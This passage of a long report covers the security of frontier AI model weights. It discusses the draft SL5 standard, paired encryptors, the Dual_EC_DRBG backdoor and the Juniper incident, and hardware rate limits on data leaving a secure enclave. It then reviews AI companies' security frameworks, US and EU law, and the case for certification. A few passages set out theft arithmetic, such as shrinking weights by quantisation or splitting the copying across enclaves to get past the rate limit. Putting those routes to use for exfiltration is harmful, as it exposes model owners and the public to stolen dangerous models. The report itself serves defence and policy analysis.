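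The two products may also be less independent than they appear. Different manufacturers can buy the same chip or use the same software library, as the makers of many products with the ROCA flaw did. The second device also helps only if its manufacturer is honest and competent, and a state may even own that manufacturer. RAND cites the Swiss company Crypto AG, which the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned and whose encryption devices they weakened.

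Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether two Level 3 encryptors are enough. They ask whether the draft should require Type 1 equipment instead, and whether any long-distance connection can be secure against a state that makes the weights a priority, even with several validated encryptors in series. For Weight Enclave traffic, they also require hardened and alarmed cable routes outside the secure area. Ordinary rules for secure rooms require such routes only for unencrypted traffic, so Thiergart and colleagues evidently don't want to depend on the encryptors alone.

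### A company that accredits its own building

Under the draft, a company's own security officer accredits its secure rooms. That officer may report to executives who have already paid for the building and want to start using it, whereas a government official who accredits a room is protecting the government's own secrets.

Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification "provides meaningful security assurance" compared with government accreditation, and leave the question open. A company could reduce the conflict of interest by hiring outside specialists to measure the shielding and attempt a break-in. Their findings would be useful evidence even without official accreditation.

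The draft also requires only an "applicable subset" of ICD 705. The right subset depends on whether the company wants to prevent only the theft of weights and keys, or also sabotage and the theft of research methods. Anyone told that a data centre "follows ICD 705" therefore needs to know which parts it follows and who inspected it.

### Dual_EC_DRBG: a weakness in the standard itself

Two encryptors from honest, unrelated companies can share a weakness if it comes from the standard both follow. This happened with Dual_EC_DRBG, the random-number method NIST approved in 2006. Anyone who could predict its output could work out the keys made from it.

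The NSA had promoted the method, which relied on two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. The standard gave their values without explaining how they were chosen. In 2007, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft pointed out that whoever chose the points could have kept a secret number e such that P = eQ. Anyone who had e could use about 32 bytes of the generator's output to predict everything it produced afterwards. Calculating e from P and Q would be practically impossible for anyone else.

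Nobody has publicly proved that the NSA kept such a number. But in September 2013, newspapers reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the agency had worked to put weaknesses into encryption standards. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG, and it removed the method from the final revised standard in 2015. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the security company RSA had received $10 million under an NSA contract that made Dual_EC_DRBG the default in one of RSA's products. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

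In 2015, Juniper Networks found unauthorised code in the software of its firewalls, which companies used to encrypt traffic between offices. Researchers discovered that someone had replaced the value of Q in Juniper's version of Dual_EC_DRBG in 2012. Anyone who knew the secret number behind the new value could have decrypted that traffic. A design that gives one state secret access can therefore give the same access to another attacker who replaces that value.

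FIPS validation offered no protection against the weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, because laboratories test whether a module follows the approved method, and the weakness was in the method itself. The tests could also miss simpler problems. OpenSSL's module passed validation even though a bug prevented its version of Dual_EC_DRBG from working at all, and OpenSSL's developers announced the bug only afterward, in late 2013.

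NIST then asked outside experts to review how it developed cryptographic standards. In 2014, they recommended that it hire more cryptographers and depend less on the NSA's expertise. In 2016, NIST published a revised process that committed it to openness, public comment and, where suitable, international competitions. It chose the methods behind its post-quantum standards ML-KEM and ML-DSA through a public process in which cryptographers around the world spent years attacking the candidates.

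These reforms make it harder to hide a deliberate weakness, but NIST still consults the NSA, and even a standard without one can become weak when someone finds a new attack. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* that on 2 December 2026 the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems from undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies. Two encryptors that use different approved algorithms would offer some protection if one algorithm failed, but the SL5 draft only requires the encryptors to come from different suppliers and doesn't require different algorithms.

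### A limit on how fast data can leave

The draft's strongest safeguard against bulk theft is hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave that limits how much data can leave per second, whatever the software inside does. The limit doesn't rely on secret keys, and it still works if nobody notices the theft.

At one megabit per second, copying out a two-terabyte file takes about 185 days. This only moves the file to the rest of the SL5 network, which has no outside connection, so the thief still needs another way to get it out of the building.

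| What the thief sends | Size | Time at one megabit per second |
|---|---|---|
| The full model | 2 terabytes | 185 days |
| The same model stored at a quarter of the precision | 500 gigabytes | 46 days |
| A small model | 10 gigabytes | 22 hours |
| A data key | 32 bytes | Less than a millisecond |

The limit works only if the weights are much larger than the results that staff legitimately need to send out. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and say that a company needs other controls where it doesn't hold. The assumption holds well for text. At about four bytes per token, one megabit per second carries roughly 30,000 tokens a second, which could support a good deal of internal research. It holds less well for video or large scientific datasets, and someone could send out a small model in a day at that rate.

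An attacker can also make the model much smaller, though somewhat less accurate, by storing each weight with fewer bits, as the second row of the table assumes. If the company has copies in four enclaves, an attacker inside all of them could take a quarter of the uncompressed model from each and also finish in 46 days. The limit has to allow for compression and the number of enclaves, but the draft does not yet suggest specific values.

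To save capacity, the draft suggests removing the model's intermediate reasoning from its answers before they leave, or sending out only summaries of results. Companies can also move programs that use a lot of data into the enclave, but this adds risk because each program might contain a flaw or a hidden way to copy the weights.

The data key is still small enough to get through. Copies of the model that have to move between enclaves travel on encrypted drives, and someone who stole both a drive and the key could decrypt the model. The draft requires physical safeguards for these drives, and the company also has to prevent anyone from exporting the keys.

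The limit also doesn't protect research methods well, because a glimpse of a screen can reveal some of them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain.

No existing certificate covers this safeguard as a whole, but a rate limiter has a simple job, so a laboratory might be able to examine it as thoroughly as the data diode with an EAL7+ certificate. The company would still have to make sure that every outgoing connection passed through the limiter, because even a thoroughly evaluated limiter can't slow data leaving through a maintenance port that bypasses it.

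### Is SL5 attainable?

When RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024, it believed that existing products could not defend an internet-connected system against a capable and determined state. RAND avoided measures that needed entirely new research or might prove impossible, but many of the measures it listed still needed development. One was a device like an HSM that could run a whole model, so that customers could use the model while the weights stayed inside the device.

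AI companies appear to be far from SL5 today. Faisal summarises a Financial Times report of December 2026, in which two people familiar with security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic placed both companies at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection makes the exact rating less certain, but in its own risk report in August, Anthropic said its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks.

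The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the group behind the draft, gives a similarly cautious forecast that, on the present course, AI will probably automate AI research before any company reaches SL5. If so, the protection would arrive after the period when Thiergart and colleagues think companies need it most.

### The case for a national programme

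In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, gives two reasons for doubting that companies will close this gap alone. A company bears only part of the harm if another country steals or sabotages its model, so it has too little incentive to pay for protection. A company that spends heavily on security may also fall behind competitors that don't.

Nevo proposes a US government effort over two to three years. The government would first study whether existing sites could be adapted, then set up small pilot facilities that could run models but not train large ones. These could house a model in an emergency if it was found to be dangerous only after training. The government would then build and own full-scale data centres and run them with private partners, as it does its national laboratories. Nevo expects this to cost tens of billions of dollars.

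The programme would also give AI companies protective technology that government agencies have so far kept to themselves. Every three months, teams from the NSA, the CIA and the military's Cyber Command would attack important AI systems using undisclosed software flaws, physical break-ins and insiders' login details. Such a test would be better evidence of resistance to a state than any certificate described so far, because the testers would have a state's methods. Each test would still show only whether one team succeeded on one occasion and, if it did, how.

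*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) likewise argues that Washington should treat the companies' security as a national responsibility rather than a private business decision. Government help would open several of the regimes now closed to AI companies, including Type 1 encryptors, trusted chip suppliers and independent accreditation of buildings.

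### What would it cost in money and lost work?

The financial cost of the measures RAND listed for SL4 and SL5 may be a smaller objection than the disruption to work. Experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow work and make collaboration harder. Some insisted that a company could not protect its weights without limiting access to a few dozen people at most. Others thought such a cut unnecessary or impossible. RAND's compromise is to let more people use the model through software that makes copying hard.

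SL5 also requires putting security ahead of keeping a service running. Engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network to diagnose a serious fault. RAND's benchmark rules out any backup method of recovering the keys, because a thief could use it too. A company that lost its keys could therefore lose the model. The paired encryptors also make failures more likely, since the line goes down if either one stops.

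A limit of one megabit per second might make training across several sites impossible. Machines that train one model together often exchange updates about as large as the model itself, and a single two-terabyte exchange would take 185 days, as long as stealing a model of that size. Thiergart and colleagues suggest a speculative alternative, in which couriers carry the updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives, and ask for better ideas.

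Nevo answers these objections by proposing to develop the tools and buildings now without requiring anyone to use them yet. That would not slow AI research by itself, and a government would not have to start construction in an emergency. But a company would still lose productivity when it switched to SL5, and its competitors may have the strongest reasons to keep working at full speed at that point.

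The isolated network is the hardest part to accept for a company that sells access to its models. The draft covers research, training and internal use, on the expectation that the most advanced models will eventually be worth more inside the company than as products. Until then, a company could keep an unreleased model in such a network, but it would need another way to protect any model that serves customers over the internet.

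## What do AI companies promise and laws require for weight security?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a framework for managing dangerous models that covers weight security. None of the three companies unconditionally promises to keep its weights from a determined nation-state. The laws let companies choose most of their defences, but require them to describe those defences publicly and do what they describe. Neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice mentions FIPS 140 or Common Criteria.

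### Which attackers does Anthropic promise to stop?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections, which it activated in May 2025. ASL (AI Safety Level) is Anthropic's own scale, so ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3.

A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), lists cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies as the attackers ASL-3 is meant to stop. The list leaves out the sophisticated insiders and states mentioned earlier, which Anthropic says no frontier developer can currently stop.

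The insider exclusion is broader than the word "sophisticated" suggests, because Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 applied that word to anyone who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. That includes the researcher and the administrator discussed earlier, the two people best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders.

Before that month, the policy had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic widened the exclusion eight days before it activated ASL-3. It reasoned that the main danger was many people using an unguarded model to make weapons, and that this was more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. It also thought that so few employees could steal a model that they added little to the risk. This argument is reasonable for amateur weapon-makers but poor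 for a state that wants the model for its own research, because the state needs only one employee to steal one copy.

The August report lists ten controls on the weights, including two-person approval for access, limits on outgoing traffic, hardware security keys and hourly re-authentication for powerful cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which, so an outsider can't tell whether, say, the two-person rule has exceptions.

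### SL4 as a recommendation

For the industry as a whole, Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once a model could replace the rare experts needed to design new chemical or biological weapons, or could automate the work of top research teams. In the second case, it also recommends controls on every insider, including the CEO.

Anthropic says it can't commit to these recommendations on its own, because a developer that stopped to meet them might let less careful competitors take the lead. It makes some exceptions. For example, if it had clear evidence that it was well ahead with a highly capable model, it would delay development until it could make a strong case that the risk was contained. When it announced this approach in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) cited RAND's judgement that SL5 was not yet possible.

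In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic considers it plausible that its models could automate research as soon as early 2027. That is months before the 1 July 2027 target date for its main security goal, which is to complete "a strong majority" of a list of improvements. Anthropic doesn't claim that finishing the list would amount to SL4, and the roadmap's goals are not firm commitments.

The roadmap records some progress on harder measures. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much they would slow its staff, and it planned to run some models in isolated environments "in the near future". It had postponed most of the corresponding physical security work. Anthropic's *Previous goals* shows that a study of confidential computing across a model's whole life was a candidate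 project in February, but the company chose two others.

### Who checks Anthropic?

Anthropic's CEO and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether its risk assessment is adequate. They then share it with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if a report covers a model that crosses the automated-research threshold and the public version omits important information. Anthropic may also arrange reviews voluntarily.

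The policy requires these reviewers to be experts in testing AI models for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't require them to know how to break into a data centre. About once a year, a separate outside review checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its security works.

Certificates have almost no role in these promises and requirements. In 2024, Anthropic published a list of planned ASL-3 controls, which included fake model weights to trap intruders and a risk council that would follow an approach "aligned with ISO 27001". Anthropic's current policy drops such lists for future models as "overly rigid". Under that policy, a developer should instead argue that its security is good enough against particular attackers.

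### A six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he wrote that Anthropic needed better security and alignment for the next generation of models than it had at the time, and wanted the extra weeks mainly to improve both. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported the delay as a follow-up to his September call for a slowdown.

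The delay is better evidence of commitment than most of the policy's wording, because the company loses time in a race where, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But the passage doesn't specify the higher standard or who will decide whether Anthropic has met it. Six weeks is also too short to replace much hardware or get a new product certified. Certifying OpenSSL's latest FIPS module took 19 months.

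### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with such frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. They include OpenAI (version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, April 2025) and Google DeepMind (version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, September 2025).

Google DeepMind makes the most direct use of RAND's levels. It recommends SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, SL3 for models that could greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate that research. Like Anthropic, it warns that its own adoption may depend on whether other companies do the same.

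OpenAI sorts dangerous abilities into two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model with High abilities needs security controls that include layered defences, restricted access and regular outside audits. OpenAI had not yet defined the controls for a model with Critical abilities, and said it would halt development of any such model until it had defined them.

| Framework | Attackers it is meant to stop | RAND levels | Who checks |
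|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | SL4, as a recommendation to the industry | Its own executives, with outside review in some cases |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Those that match the RAND level for each danger | SL2 to SL4, as recommendations | Its own governance bodies |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Those that its own threat modelling identifies | None | Its own safety group and executives, with outside security auditors |

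A company that clearly states the limits of its security promises can look worse than one that is vague. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025), part of an outside comparison of AI companies, notes that Anthropic clearly defines which attackers are in and out of scope. This makes Anthropic's promise easier to check, but it also lets critics identify exactly what the promise leaves out.

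### What the laws require

**California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the developer protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". It must also explain how the developer incorporates national and international standards, but the developer chooses which ones. Anthropic responded with a Frontier Compliance Framework that covers how it protects its weights.

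Anthropic explained when it endorsed the bill that companies that break their published commitments face fines. This gives the commitments some force, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less, because a company that promises to stop only criminals can't break the law by failing to stop state hackers.

SB 53 also requires companies to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The theft of model weights counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service stole a company's best model and nobody was hurt, the company would have no duty to report the theft under that clause.

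**New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows California's approach but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident.

**Illinois's SB 315**, unlike the other two states' laws, requires annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. How much these audits reveal about weight security will depend on what the auditors test. If they only check whether a company follows its own framework, they will miss whatever the framework leaves out.

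**The EU's AI Act** requires "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models and their physical infrastructure. Companies can show that they comply by following the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all signed. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers it intends to stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors".

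The code therefore doesn't explicitly require companies to protect against states, but it does require them to consider insiders. Anthropic's ASL-3 covers only insiders who have no means of accessing the weights. Whether that satisfies the code is debatable, and the EU's AI Office, which supervises the largest models, would have to decide.

The code is the most technical of the four. It specifies 256-bit encryption of stored weights, with the keys in a TPM, and confidential computing where appropriate. It doesn't require the TPM to be certified or the encryption module to be validated, so a company could follow this part of the code with a TPM that no laboratory has examined. Signatories may also use other measures that achieve the same aim.

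METR (2025) combined the requirements of the code and SB 53 into one template for companies. Under the code, a framework must be "state-of-the-art" but needs to describe the company's measures only at a high level.

### How secure are the companies now?

None of these frameworks or laws produces a public rating, so the available estimates come from people with private knowledge. In the May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) judged that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have started on SL4 measures, while some were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force and based the estimate on informal contact with the companies, not on an audit.

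The December 2026 Financial Times report described earlier put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The two estimates come from different people using different methods, so they may not be directly comparable. Taken at face value, they suggest little movement in a year and a half, but a company can improve a great deal without reaching the next level. Both estimates are consistent with Anthropic's own account of which attackers it can't stop.

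Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to get harder, according to the summary of its August report. Each new computing provider adds places to attack, and some providers have weaker security than others. AI is improving attackers' abilities faster than defenders can adapt. And as companies make it harder to misuse their models through ordinary accounts, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

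### Should governments require certificates?

None of the people and organisations quoted here proposes accepting a FIPS 140 or Common Criteria certificate as enough to satisfy a law on weight security. They disagree about how far the law should prescribe particular controls and who should check those controls.

The best argument for a common standard is that it would make companies' security easier to compare. At present, one company reports ASL-3, another refers to RAND levels and a third uses its own "High" standard, so a regulator can't easily rank them. Anthropic concedes, in the same policy that rejects fixed lists, that one company's idea of a good risk assessment "may be very different from another's".

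*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) calls for NIST or an industry body to write a detailed catalogue of controls for frontier AI, like SP 800-53, which lists roughly 1,000. As of 2026, NIST has not published its planned overlay for AI developers, which would supply part of such a catalogue.

Outside checking has broad support in principle. The more than 20 experts and leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked protocols for auditing AI companies seventh in importance and specifications for the most demanding break-in tests second in cost-effectiveness. Several members of Gekker's team work for Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), which sells such audits and tests. The paper discloses that its recommendations could expand the company's market, and RAND asked independent reviewers to look for bias. The advice may still be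 right, but a government that followed it would want more than one firm able to do the work.

Governments can also set security requirements through their contracts. In *Frontier model security* (2023), Anthropic called NIST's framework for secure software development and a related industry scheme, SLSA, the "gold-standard". It suggested making practices like these a condition of government contracts, along with a rule that nobody should have permanent access to critical systems without a colleague's approval. FIPS 140 spread through procurement rules, which don't require a new law. But such rules may cover only the systems that serve the government, not the cluster where a company trains its next model.

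Thiergart instead suggests rewarding companies that reach a given security level, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. Someone would still need to confirm the level, and it should not be the company itself, which could have hundreds of millions of dollars in electricity costs at stake.

One argument against a mandate is that a company that must hold a certificate will spend money on passing the examination, whether or not that is the best use of it. Hurst and 808bits describe this effect in FIPS 140, where vendors may keep selling a validated version with a known flaw. Neither was writing about model weights, but an AI company whose licence depended on a certificate would face the same pressure.

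Standards also change slowly. In *The need for transparency in frontier AI*, Anthropic argues for minimum requirements that leave room for practices to develop, because the field is still young. This is convincing for new technology such as confidential computing, where researchers broke major protections within months of one another, but much less so for encrypting backups or requiring two people to approve access. Those measures are decades old, so a law could require them now with little risk of their becoming obsolete.

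The most practical objection to mandating certification is that no existing scheme fits the protection of model weights. A government could already require a certified hardware security module (HSM), but the certificate would not cover the accelerators, the access policy or the people who write that policy. A mandate based on today's certificates would therefore mostly cover the parts of the system that thieves already have good reason to avoid.

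Anthropic (2026) takes a middle position in its June 2026 proposals for US law. Large developers would have to maintain a security programme "scaled to the consequences of compromise", give a government agency detailed documentation on request, and run regular break-in tests that cover both insiders and outsiders. Any unauthorised copying of the weights would count as a critical safety incident even if it caused no injuries, which would close the gap in California's definition.

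Two further proposals address familiar weaknesses of certification. Under the first, complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits, so the company would still have a reason to fix problems the rules missed. Under the second, an agency could rate evaluators and assign them at random to stop companies from choosing the most lenient one. Common Criteria lacks this safeguard because vendors choose and pay their own laboratories.

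The proposals are weaker on who tests the security itself. The developer would conduct the break-in tests and tell the agency only the categories of problems found and whether it had fixed them. The government would run its own tests later, as trials. The "annual certification" in the plan is the developer's own statement that it followed its framework, with penalties for lying. Anthropic would be subject to these rules, so it has an interest in keeping them workable.

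*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published by November, goes further. It proposes legislation built on five principles, including testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside the company with access like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun working with such evaluators. They could see whether staff follow the two-person rule, while a visiting auditor checking a sample of records might miss violations. But these evaluators are also additional insiders, and Anthropic's June proposals would require evaluators with privileged access to maintain security that matches that access.
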